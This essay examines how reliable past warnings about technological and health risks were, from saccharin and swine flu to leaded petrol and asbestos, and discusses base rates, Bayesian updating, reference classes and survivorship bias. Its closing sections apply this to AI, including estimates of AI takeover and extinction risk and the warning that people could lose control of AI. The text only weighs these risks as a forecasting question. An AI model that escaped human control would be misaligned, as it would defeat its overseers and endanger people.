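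A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if authorities had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave scientists "high confidence" (at least 67 percent) that the risk did not exist. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies, then by national agencies, and finally for articles in scientific journals.

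Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), published an updated account that lists a verdict for every case.

| Verdict | What it means | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows that the activity could do harm | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer, acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified crops |
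| Unregulated alarm | People raised an alarm, but no authority imposed rules | 11 | Vaccines and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | The critic dismissed one danger and overlooked others | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk trade-off | Reducing one danger could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | The case met the definition | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, southern corn leaf blight |

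These verdicts contradict some critics of regulation, who had listed global warming, damage to the ozone layer, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer as overreactions. Accusations that regulators are overreacting are evidently often wrong.

Hansen and Tickner also concluded that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives" (missed warnings), but they had not counted the missed warnings. The 2001 book deliberately collected such cases, so it proves that they happen but doesn't show how often.

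### Why 4 in 88 is not an error rate

The 88 cases are accusations of error, not a sample of warnings, so dividing four by 88 doesn't show that warnings are wrong 5 percent of the time. A hospital that investigated 88 complaints of wrong diagnosis and upheld four would learn something about complaints, but not what share of all its diagnoses were wrong.

Even within the 88, the share of false alarms depends heavily on what a scorer does with the other categories.

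| How the scorer treats the cases | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Leave out the undecided cases | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Leave out the undecided cases and count every unregulated alarm as false | 15 of 56 | 27% |
| Count every undecided case and every unregulated alarm as false | 47 of 88 | 53% |

The last two rows understate how many warnings were right. The unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. Some undecided warnings have also gained support since 2013. In 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified PFOA, a chemical long used to make Teflon, as carcinogenic to humans. Others have lost support. A large review commissioned by the WHO found in 2024 that mobile phones were not linked to brain cancer.

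The published figure is too favorable to the warnings, because the definition makes it hard for a warning to count as false. Hansen and Tickner themselves noted that the cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans." A cancer warning could therefore remain undecided for decades even if the substance were harmless.

The definition also leaves out false alarms that did not lead to regulation, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Much larger studies found no link. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the interpretation in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine throughout, so Hansen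 and Tickner classified the case as an unregulated alarm.

That classification makes sense in a study of regulators, but in a study of warnings this would be one of the clearest false alarms on record, and a harmful one. The share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to about 80 percent in 2003–04. In 2008 British health officials announced that measles was again spreading continuously in the country.

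Hansen and Tickner also mixed up two scares when they wrote that people suspected thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative that was never in the MMR vaccine. Other childhood vaccines did contain it, and in 1999 American health agencies asked manufacturers to remove it as a precaution. If that request counts as regulation, it looks like a fifth false positive.

Lawsuits can also remove a safe product without any action by a regulator. In 1983 the American maker of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, stopped selling it after parents sued over birth defects that later research did not connect to the drug. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013. The list includes Bendectin as another unregulated alarm.

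### Cox's criticism and the overlap between the counts

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomed the attempt to count but argued that the researchers had called many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm. In his view, they sometimes treated cautious upper estimates of a danger as true values, and statistical associations as proof of cause and effect. They also counted a risk as real because scientists did not know of a safe dose, or because a company had contaminated its own product. Cox pointed out that even a nonexistent risk could count as real under such rules, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

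Some of their verdicts support him. They classified acid rain as a real risk because it had damaged sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir high in the mountains of the eastern United States. The same government assessment found that most forests were not known to have suffered. The single verdict of "real" therefore doesn't distinguish a correct warning about those mountain forests from a much too strong warning that acid rain would ruin forests in general.

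Their treatment of nuclear power has a similar problem. Critics had said that halting American plant construction after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was an overreaction to the danger of radiation. Hansen and Tickner replied that reactors were also expensive and produced waste. Those may be good reasons not to build reactors, but they don't show that people living near them were in danger.

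Hansen and colleagues replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner accepted that such judgments are partly subjective and that other researchers might find a different number of false positives. They said they had tried to make their verdicts open enough for others to check, and remained confident that the number was small because they had examined so many cases. Examining many cases reduces the effect of occasional mistakes, but it doesn't correct for a judging rule that leans in one direction, which was Cox's complaint.

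Mazur's book is not an independent check on this count, because Hansen and Tickner credit it for seven of their 88 cases and Lawless's book for one more. They presumably took those seven because Mazur had judged the warnings false, but they classified none of them as a false positive and considered two, mercury in fish and the flavoring monosodium glutamate (MSG), to be real risks. If Mazur had accepted both changes, he would have counted 20 valid warnings out of 31, or 65 percent instead of 58 percent.

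He would have had good reason to accept the changed verdict on mercury, which can harm a developing baby's brain when a pregnant woman eats a lot of contaminated fish. The case for changing the verdict on MSG is weaker, because controlled trials have not found that ordinary amounts consistently make people ill.

### What false alarms cost

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of epidemics suggested that another was due. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

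Some people had doubts. A member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and officials rejected the idea because distribution would take too long. In Britain, researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed only minor symptoms. The program went ahead and reached about 40 million people, but the epidemic never came. Officials stopped the program in December after reports that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

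The federal government spent more than $100 million on the program, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. According to Hansen and Tickner, compensation and legal costs probably added about $100 million.

Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a similar loss, it would have been worth the planned $135 million even with only about a 3.5 percent chance of a pandemic. That calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which officials did not foresee, and the option of waiting.

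Swine flu is an odd example of misplaced fear of technology, because the false alarm was about a virus and the technology was the vaccine. The committee member who wanted to wait was the technology skeptic in this report's terms, and had a point in saying that one should be careful about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. The false alarm over southern corn leaf blight was also about a disease, and it led the government to have farmers plant extra corn in 1971. Officials wrongly feared a technology in only two of the four cases, saccharin and food irradiation.

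The artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 Congress required products containing it to carry a warning. Congress lifted the requirement in 2000, after scientists had concluded that saccharin caused cancer in rats through a process that did not seem to occur in people. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody could have known this in 1977.

Officials might have put less trust in the rat studies, however. Spiked's *Risk, cancer and manmade chemicals* (2005) reports that about half of all chemicals tested on rodents at high doses cause cancer in them, including about half of the natural ones. Researchers often test chemicals they already suspect, so the share among all chemicals may be lower. But when a test is positive so often, a positive result is weak evidence that a small amount of the chemical will harm a person. The mistake did fairly little harm, because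 saccharin stayed on sale and anyone who distrusted the label could choose another sweetener or sugar.

Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria in food. American regulators approved it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew approval for bacon in 1968 after a review found harmful effects in animals, including fewer surviving offspring. They approved no other uses until the 1980s. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe to eat, and later reviews agreed.

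No complete estimate of the cost of that delay exists. The US Department of Agriculture calculated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food, so earlier approval might not have changed much. Hansen and Tickner add that farms and factories could prevent much of this illness through better hygiene, and that irradiation might help them hide dirty conditions. Those are fair arguments about policy, but they don't affect whether the original warning was true.

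### What missed warnings cost

In the early 1920s, American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924, five workers died and dozens fell ill after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the public faced the greater danger. He expected lead from exhaust to poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed.

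The companies suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. After studying about 250 drivers and garage workers for a few months, the committee found no good reason for a ban. It also said that longer exposure might reveal slower damage and that the government should continue the research. Sales resumed, and for decades the industry paid for most of the research.

The United States began removing lead from petrol in the 1970s, and the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters by about 1990. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 the sociologist Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The total depends on assumptions about how much a given amount of lead lowers IQ, but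 hardly any scientist now doubts that the harm was large.

Asbestos took even longer. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers. In 1930 a government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. The government introduced rules on dust the next year, but they covered only some factories, and builders went on using asbestos for decades. Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Because the diseases it causes develop slowly, asbestos still kills about 5,000 people a year there.

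Sometimes people act on a warning in one place and ignore it in others. From 1917 to 1924, about 800 young women in New Jersey painted watch dials with radium paint, shaping the brushes with their tongues. Harrison Martland began publishing studies of the damage in 1925, and by 1931 eighteen of the women had died. Mazur recounts that employers changed how they painted dials, but few people applied Martland's finding that tiny doses could kill. Doctors kept using X-rays for minor complaints such as acne, probably exposing millions of people to dangerous amounts. Mazur had his tonsils treated with X-rays in 1944, a procedure that researchers later found could cause thyroid cancer.

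Lead and asbestos did much more harm than the swine flu program or the saccharin label. But people remember lead and asbestos because they were disasters, so we can't use them to estimate how much harm a typical missed warning does.

### Larger counts in medicine

Drug regulators keep better records than historians do. In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 (32 percent), the agency later withdrew the drug, added its most serious type of warning or issued a safety alert. Anyone who had warned that testing might have missed a serious problem with each of the 222 drugs would have been right about nearly a third. But the study counted drugs rather than warnings people had made, so it leaves out warnings that proved unfounded, as well as dangers that nobody discovered.

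A 2022 study by Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues started from the warnings, examining 603 possible safety problems that the agency had identified between 2008 and 2019 from reports by patients, doctors and companies. The agency had finished looking into about two thirds of them, and more than three quarters of those led to some action, usually a change to the drug's label. When the researchers looked for published studies on a smaller group of these problems, they found support for only about a third of the actions. The agency may have had unpublished evidence for the others, so they were not necessarily mistakes.

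These warnings succeeded more often than those Mazur studied, if official action counts as success. But specialists had already sorted through a huge number of individual reports before listing the 603, so their record is little guide to how often alarms that reach the public without such screening are right.

The World Health Organization's cancer agency has assessed more than a thousand chemicals, jobs, habits and other possible causes of cancer. It has found about one in eight to be definitely carcinogenic to humans and has classed about half as "not classifiable." Many of that half are there for lack of evidence, so they shouldn't all be counted as false alarms. The agency also rates the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so a substance in its top category may add very little to anyone's risk.

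### Warnings missing from the counts

Mazur and Lawless both started with alarms that had reached the news, but most decisions about risk never do. Mazur has pointed out that officials make thousands of uncontroversial ones every year, on matters such as building standards, food inspection and new drugs. An engineer may warn that a bridge design is weak and see it fixed that afternoon, or raise a needless objection and quickly withdraw it. Nobody knows how often such warnings are right, so nobody can say whether including them would raise or lower Mazur's 58 percent.

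Some warnings that never reached the news were right, and people ignored them. A reviewer in the library magazine *Choice*, quoted on the publisher's page for Mazur's book, noted that there was no comparable study of warnings that were "unheeded, unhyped, and later proved true." Researchers could look for such warnings in company files and inspectors' reports, as lawyers have done in asbestos cases. They would also have to record the unfounded complaints in the same files, to avoid the mistake of interviewing only the people who predicted disasters.

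Mazur and Hansen's team both counted warnings about illness, injury and environmental damage. Neither included warnings of social harm, such as predictions that machines would destroy a trade, that television would weaken civic life or that a new technology would give a government too much power. Mazur could wait for scientists to agree on whether a chemical causes cancer, but there is no such agreement about many social warnings, even after a century. Researchers could still count how many of the more definite ones were right, for instance by comparing every prediction about jobs in a set of parliamentary hearings with later employment records.

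## What can past warnings tell us about a new one?

Past warnings can give a starting estimate of how likely a new one is to be true, but a single story about an old mistake is almost no help. People often argue from one anyway. In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to a Twitter thread that used old fears of coffee to mock fears of AI. In his summary, people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe too.

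Alexander thought this was no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. But intelligent people he respected kept using the coffee argument, so he looked for a reading of it that made sense.

### What the coffee argument could mean

Dismissing a new warning because past ones were wrong might be a clumsy way of saying that most technologies turn out well. Alexander doubted this, because people make the same argument using old fears of overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. They might instead mean that the world never ends. But those fears were that many people would die, not that the world would end, and events such as the Second World War and the AIDS epidemic have killed many people.

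The coffee story could also serve as an existence proof, a single case showing that people can be wrong about a danger. That refutes anyone who is completely certain that AI will be a disaster, but few people are. Someone who only expects a disaster already accepts that they could be wrong, so the story gives them no reason to change their mind, just as hearing about a lottery winner is no reason to expect to win.

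People might also tell the story to remind listeners of other false alarms, such as the panic over violent video games. Alexander replied that listeners also know of dangers people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. Recalling false alarms is useful only if they are more common than neglected dangers, and he didn't think anybody had shown that. Mazur's count is one of the few attempts to find out, and it found that 58 percent of old health warnings were valid.

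Finally, coffee might be one item of evidence among many. Alexander compared it to an article arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks might reasonably make a reader a little more confident that Russia will win. How much more depends on how the writer found the fact, and one chosen at random would be better evidence than one chosen because it favors Russia. If the war depends on a hundred such things, even the weaker side will be ahead in some of them, so a writer looking for Russian advantages is bound to find one.

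The same is true of warnings. Suppose historians have a list of 200 past warnings. Someone looking for a false alarm will find one whether the list contains 190 of them or only 10, so finding the coffee story doesn't help anyone decide which kind of list they have. A warning drawn at random would help a great deal, because it would be a false alarm 95 percent of the time with the first list and 5 percent with the second.

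### Rutherford's moonshine

Alexander then noticed that others on his own side who worry about AI argue in the same way. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "the merest moonshine." The next day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) told this story in *Of myths and moonshine* to show how quickly an insight can follow an expert's claim that something is impossible.

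The story of Rutherford's mistake shows only that one expert was wrong to call one thing impossible. Experts also call perpetual motion machines impossible, and they are right. Anyone using Rutherford's mistake as evidence about AI would need to know how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible.

The story refutes the claim that breakthroughs never come soon after experts have ruled them out. But the idea that Szilard came up with in a day in 1933 was only an idea. He did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, and he had no evidence that one could work until March 1939, more than five years later, when he saw uranium give off the neutrons it would need.

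### How easily people take fright

The coffee argument makes more sense as a claim about people. If they can panic over a harmless drink, their panic is weak evidence of danger. A household whose smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast will soon stop running outside. That is reasonable as long as the family remembers that false alarms don't make a real fire less likely, and checks for fire in some other way.

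The same limit applies to Andreessen's claim that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic. Anyone who accepts it should ignore the panic over AI and ask how often important new technologies do serious harm.

Several of Alexander's readers defended the coffee argument on behalf of non-experts, who may be unable to find the mistake in either a clever case for disaster or an equally clever case against it. Non-experts do know that many people have predicted disaster and that the world is still here, and they may sensibly trust that record over arguments they can't judge. This is a fair defense of a busy person's skepticism, but it is less useful to a government, which can pay people to examine the arguments.

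The defense also works better against public alarm than against warnings from specialists. Stories about coffee drinkers' wives and nervous kings are evidence about how easily the public and its rulers take fright, but they hardly help us judge how easily atmospheric chemists do.

### How to update a base rate

Once someone has a base rate, Bayes' rule shows how to adjust it for what they know about a particular warning. The rule, which comes from the work of the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, is simplest when written in odds. If 20 warnings in 100 are true, the odds that a warning is true are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Then

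odds after learning about a feature = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of true warnings that have the feature divided by the share of false warnings that have it.

In an invented example, 20 out of 100 past warnings about food additives were true. The person giving the warning had published measurements of the harm in 60 percent of the true cases and 30 percent of the false ones, so true warnings were twice as likely to come with published measurements.

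| | True warnings | False warnings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| With published measurements | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| Without them | 8 | 56 | 12.5% |
| All | 20 | 80 | 20% |

The rule gives the same answer as the table. Odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 2, become 2 to 4, or a one in three chance that the warning is true. A new warning backed by measurements deserves more attention than an ordinary one, but it is still more likely to be false than true. With Mazur's 58 percent as the base rate, the same backing would raise the chance to about 73 percent. Two people who agree on how good the evidence is can therefore still disagree about whether to believe the warning, because they start from different base rates.

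The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is 2 in the example because measurements are twice as common among true warnings as among false ones. Warnings with measurements are also 2.7 times as likely to be true as warnings without them, but it would be a mistake to use that number in the rule. The same is true of Mazur's "more than twice" for warnings from research institutions, because he compared how often warnings from different sources were true.

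Another mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If two features of a warning each double the odds that it is true, together they quadruple those odds only if neither feature makes the other more likely once we know whether the warning is true. For example, a university's measurements and a newspaper article about them should count as one piece of evidence.

Some features of a warning are about as common in sound warnings as in mistaken ones (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so they shouldn't change the odds that a new warning is right. People who gave sound warnings about new dangers said much the same thing that Andreessen complains people who fear machines always say, that this time is different, so the phrase shouldn't count for or against a critic.

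### One warning, three base rates

All this assumes that we know which group of past warnings to compare a new one with, but a warning, like the young driver seeking insurance, belongs to several groups. Philosophers usually treat this "reference class problem" as a problem only for people who define probability as how often something happens. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that it also affects the main rival definitions, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so calling an estimate a personal judgment doesn't avoid the problem.

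In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff considered the warning that AI more capable than people could cause human extinction. He put the warning in several reference classes and estimated a fifty-year risk from each. Three of these classes show the problem clearly.

| Reference class | What he looked at | Average estimate over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological weapons | 0.005% |
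| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | None of them caused extinction | 3.9% |
| Arrivals of a much more capable species | How many other species died out | 6.7% |

The highest estimate is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The warning belongs to all three classes, and there are good reasons for and against using each. Asteroids are a natural comparison for judging how hard it is to wipe out humanity, but an asteroid does not pursue goals or respond to what people do. Superhuman AI is clearly an invention, but someone has to decide which past inventions seemed threatening. The comparison with species is already common in arguments about AI. But animals have often died out through hunting and disease, and AI might not threaten people in those ways.

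A similar choice arises within each class. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The average is about 6 percent per species across all eight, and about 0.1 percent across the roughly 450 species of primate. The right comparison depends on whether superhuman AI would resemble humans in particular or clever animals in general.

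The estimate from inventions depends just as much on how finely someone divides them. If *n* threatening inventions have caused no extinctions, the standard formula that Freitas-Groff used gives a chance of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next one will. Counting seven broad types of invention gives about 6 percent, while counting 80 separate inventions over the same history gives about 0.6 percent.

People who disagree about the future can therefore keep proposing classes that suit them. Someone who thinks AI is harmless can put the warning among prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. A comment on *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a 2009 online discussion, called this "reference class tennis." The discussion also points to agreeing on the class in advance as a partial solution. Officials who forecast the cost of a new railway can do this, because there are many finished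 railways and hardly anyone disputes what a railway is.

Freitas-Groff, who describes his own figures as rough, thinks the dispute over reference classes is less damaging than it looks, because some classes are more plausible than others and people can see which ones they need to reach a high or low number. That seems right, though it makes the classes more useful for understanding a disagreement than for settling it. Two people who argue about whether the risk is 0.005 or 6.7 percent may underneath disagree about whether AI is more like a falling rock or a rival species, and they would do better to argue about that directly.

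### Warnings that nobody could live to confirm

Mazur could look up what later happened to people who were exposed to a chemical, but nobody could do this for a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record the outcome. Historians would find that no such warning had ever come true, whether their world was very dangerous or very safe. This is an extreme form of survivorship bias, and philosophers disagree about how much it matters.

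*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivorship bias can make people greatly underestimate the risk of disasters that few would survive. The title refers to the disasters that no observer could find in their own past. Suppose that in any million years there is a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and that humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have no eruption in a million years, and people are alive on all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and people are alive on only 50. Of the 550 planets with survivors, then, only 50, or one in 11, have had an eruption. Survivors who took that figure as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

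The factor grows as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive an event, no planet that still has people on it will have one in its past, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should put no confidence in estimates based on the historical record of such events.

Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth or make empty space collapse into a different state. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years, and the Earth and Moon were still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody could have observed anything else. They still accept that the danger is tiny, because if space often collapsed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Max Tegmark and Bostrom had used this reasoning to calculate that such a collapse happens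 in our galaxy less than once in a billion years.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic about volcanoes but rejects the conclusion. A record without an extinction is still evidence, even though survivors could not have seen any other kind, because there might have been no survivors. Suppose each century brings either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of extinction, and nobody knows which. Over ten centuries, people would survive on about 904 planets in 1,000 at the lower risk, but on only about one in 1,000 at the higher risk. People alive after ten centuries therefore have strong evidence that the risk is low.

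In the volcano example, survivors see fewer eruptions than the true chance would predict, but their survival is also evidence that the true chance is low. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so over a long enough period the frequency that survivors observe is a good estimate of the true chance. In his view, the earlier argument neglects a base rate because it ignores the evidence about the danger that survival had already provided.

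Thomas compares two studies of diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food, the fact that none of them died young is not evidence for the diet. If the researcher chose ten people at random in their youth and all of them reached 100, that would be impressive. To decide which study our situation resembles, Thomas imagines a Martian who is in no danger from Earth's volcanoes and reads our geological record. She could have found a dead planet, so she can treat our survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. A human with the same record knows no more about volcanoes than she does, so should reach the same conclusion.

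This depends on treating our own existence as evidence, rather than as a given. Philosophers dispute that, and Thomas acknowledges that part of his analysis rests on a contested view. But he seems to have the better argument. Someone who survives fifty rounds of Russian roulette should strongly suspect that the gun is empty, even though they couldn't have suspected anything if they had died.

Even if Thomas is right, a clean record supports only limited conclusions about warnings. Suppose people warned that each of 20 inventions would end humanity, and all 20 arrived without doing so. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving all 20 would have been about one in a million. If each had carried a 10 percent chance, it would have been about 12 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that most such warnings are true, but we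 can't use it to tell a small risk from none.

Survival is also evidence only about dangers that people have faced. Humans have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for about 300,000 years, so their survival is good evidence about how dangerous those are. They have lived with nuclear weapons only since 1945, so their survival is weaker evidence about them, and it is no evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet.

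### Near misses and smaller disasters

People can also learn from disasters that did not kill everyone. Ćirković and colleagues mention the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. Later archaeological work suggests that people in some places coped well. The eruption is useful evidence either way because survivors left traces.

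Past events are most useful for estimating the risk from asteroids. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls as their size increases, so they can extend that pattern to impacts larger than any they have observed. Scientists also used data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. They can check their estimates against craters on other planets and moons, where survivorship bias is not a problem because impacts there could not have killed the people studying them.

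Extrapolating from small impacts to large ones works because the same physical process produces both. It is harder to extrapolate from small accidents with a technology. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance that an AI system would kill eight billion people from the frequency of serious AI incidents so far, and called the result "tenuous." A faulty program that misroutes ambulances may have little in common with whatever could kill everyone.

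Near misses are also hard to interpret. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. Someone who fears nuclear war will point out that the system failed, while someone less worried will point out that Petrov caught the error. Both are right, and to estimate the danger we need to know how often such errors happen and how often someone stops them. A long list of near misses with no war makes both rates look high.

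### Should a new kind of warning get any credence?

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think that nobody can find a useful base rate for extinction caused by AI. They describe a spectrum of how well the past predicts the future. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones, and an insurer's estimate of accident risk might change by only a fifth or so if it used a different set of drivers. Wars and treaties are harder to classify, and extinction caused by AI resembles past events even less. They argue that animal extinctions and industrial accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

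They conclude that a warning of this kind deserves no special trust. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they write, nobody should take the number seriously without seeing their evidence. A good record in other kinds of forecasting would not help them much either. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts, scored by a common method, to show reliably that a forecaster who always gives the true probability is better than one who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Someone who greatly exaggerates very rare dangers can therefore have an excellent reputation.

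This is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, but it does not show that the true number is low. A commenter on the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know that if the risk is so difficult to estimate.

A warning can be sound even if no similar warning has been confirmed before. When Molina and Rowland published theirs in 1974, no gas made by people was known to have damaged the ozone layer, but good chemistry gave people reason to believe the warning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reliable theory can take the place of past cases, but they don't think anyone has such a theory about AI. Whether they are right depends on the arguments about AI itself, not on the failures of unrelated warnings.

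### When is an uncertain warning worth acting on?

People often have to decide what to do before they know whether a warning is true. A simple rule is to act when

p · L · r > C

Here *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *L* is the loss if it is true and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and *C* is the cost of acting, including any benefits people would give up.

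Suppose the new warning is that a food additive will cause $300 million worth of illness. A ban would prevent only 60 percent of that, because some people have already eaten too much of the additive. Replacing it would cost $40 million. The probabilities come from the earlier table.

| What regulators know | p | p · L · r | Is a $40 million ban worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning has no measurements behind it | 12.5% | $22.5 million | No |
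| Only the base rate | 20% | $36 million | No |
| The warning has measurements behind it | 33% | $60 million | Yes |

In the last row, the ban is worthwhile even though the warning is twice as likely to be false as true. Regulators who followed this rule would issue many bans that later looked unnecessary, and a historian who counted only those bans would think the regulators had panicked. The rule can also favor ignoring a warning that is probably true, if the harm is small or the remedy is expensive.

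Regulators can also study the problem before deciding whether to act. Suppose measurements support the warning and a $2 million study could settle the question before the additive did any more harm. An immediate ban is worth $20 million on average, which is the $60 million in the table minus the ban's cost. Waiting for the study is worth about $45 million, because regulators would pay for the ban only if they needed it. But if the delay meant that a ban could prevent only 30 percent of the illness, waiting would be worth about $15 million, and an immediate ban would be better.

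The rule has a serious weakness when the possible loss is enormous. Suppose a stranger claims that a new telephone will kill all eight billion people on Earth, and an official puts the chance of this at one in a million. The expected loss is 8,000 lives. If the government would normally spend $1 million to save a life, then under the rule it should spend up to $8 billion to stop the telephone. If the stranger adds, without any new evidence, that extinction would also prevent a trillion future people from being born, the figure rises to about a trillion dollars.

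Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up in life by believing. They worry that it leads some people to treat extinction as everyone's top priority whatever the evidence. They also point out that a finite loss can cause trouble too. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 percent risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so they think a government should be able to explain to the public where the 1 percent came from.

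One response is to lower *p* when someone raises *L* without offering more evidence. This handles the cases of the stranger and the telephone, but nobody can say exactly how far *p* should fall. Another is to consider that acting may also cause disasters. If banning the telephone has an equally tiny chance of leading to a fatal war, the two risks may cancel out, and *r* could even be negative. A government could also ignore every risk below some fixed probability, but then someone could divide a large danger into many small ones, and the government would ignore them all.

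Some small probabilities still deserve attention. Homeowners reasonably insure against fire even though well under 1 percent of homes burn in a year. They have good records of how often houses burn, whereas the official had only a stranger's word and a guess. Many warnings fall between these two cases, and Alexander conceded that nobody has a good theory of where sensible caution ends and Pascal's wager begins.

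## What does this record imply for present warnings about AI?

Past warnings help in judging some present warnings about AI but are almost no help with others. People who warned that they would lose their own jobs to machines, or that a product was unsafe, were right often enough that similar warnings about AI should be taken seriously. Critics of new media were sometimes right, but the effects researchers could measure were mostly modest. No earlier technology resembles AI closely enough to show whether people will lose control of it.

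### Matching AI warnings to past ones

Most warnings about AI belong to one of four families.

| Warning about AI | Closest past warnings | How those turned out | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Spinners, weavers and threshers on machines | Often right about their own trades, while predictions of lasting mass unemployment were wrong | Earlier machines could not do most mental work |
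| Persuasion and mental harm | Critics of radio, television and social media | Some real effects, mostly small on average | A chatbot answers each user individually |
| Accidents and misuse | Health warnings of 1948–71 | 58 percent valid in Mazur's count | A chemical stays the same while scientists study it, but companies replace AI models within months |
| Loss of human control | None that fits well | No invention has ended humanity | No earlier invention could make plans of its own |

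The mismatch matters a great deal for warnings about job losses. Nineteenth-century predictions of permanent mass unemployment failed partly because machines replaced strength and dexterity but not judgment, so people moved into jobs that needed judgment. Economists disagree about whether that could happen again. In Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, Anton Korinek warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any mental task a person can, might leave few jobs that only people can do. The labor economist David Autor is more hopeful, because he thinks AI tools could let people without medical degrees do some of a doctor's work. He cites a study in which clinicians new to lung ultrasound took good images with an AI tool's help.

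The history of weaving and bootmaking is a reasonable guide to the tools Autor describes, which need a person to use them, but a poor guide to Korinek's AGI, which does not.

### Hinton and the radiologists

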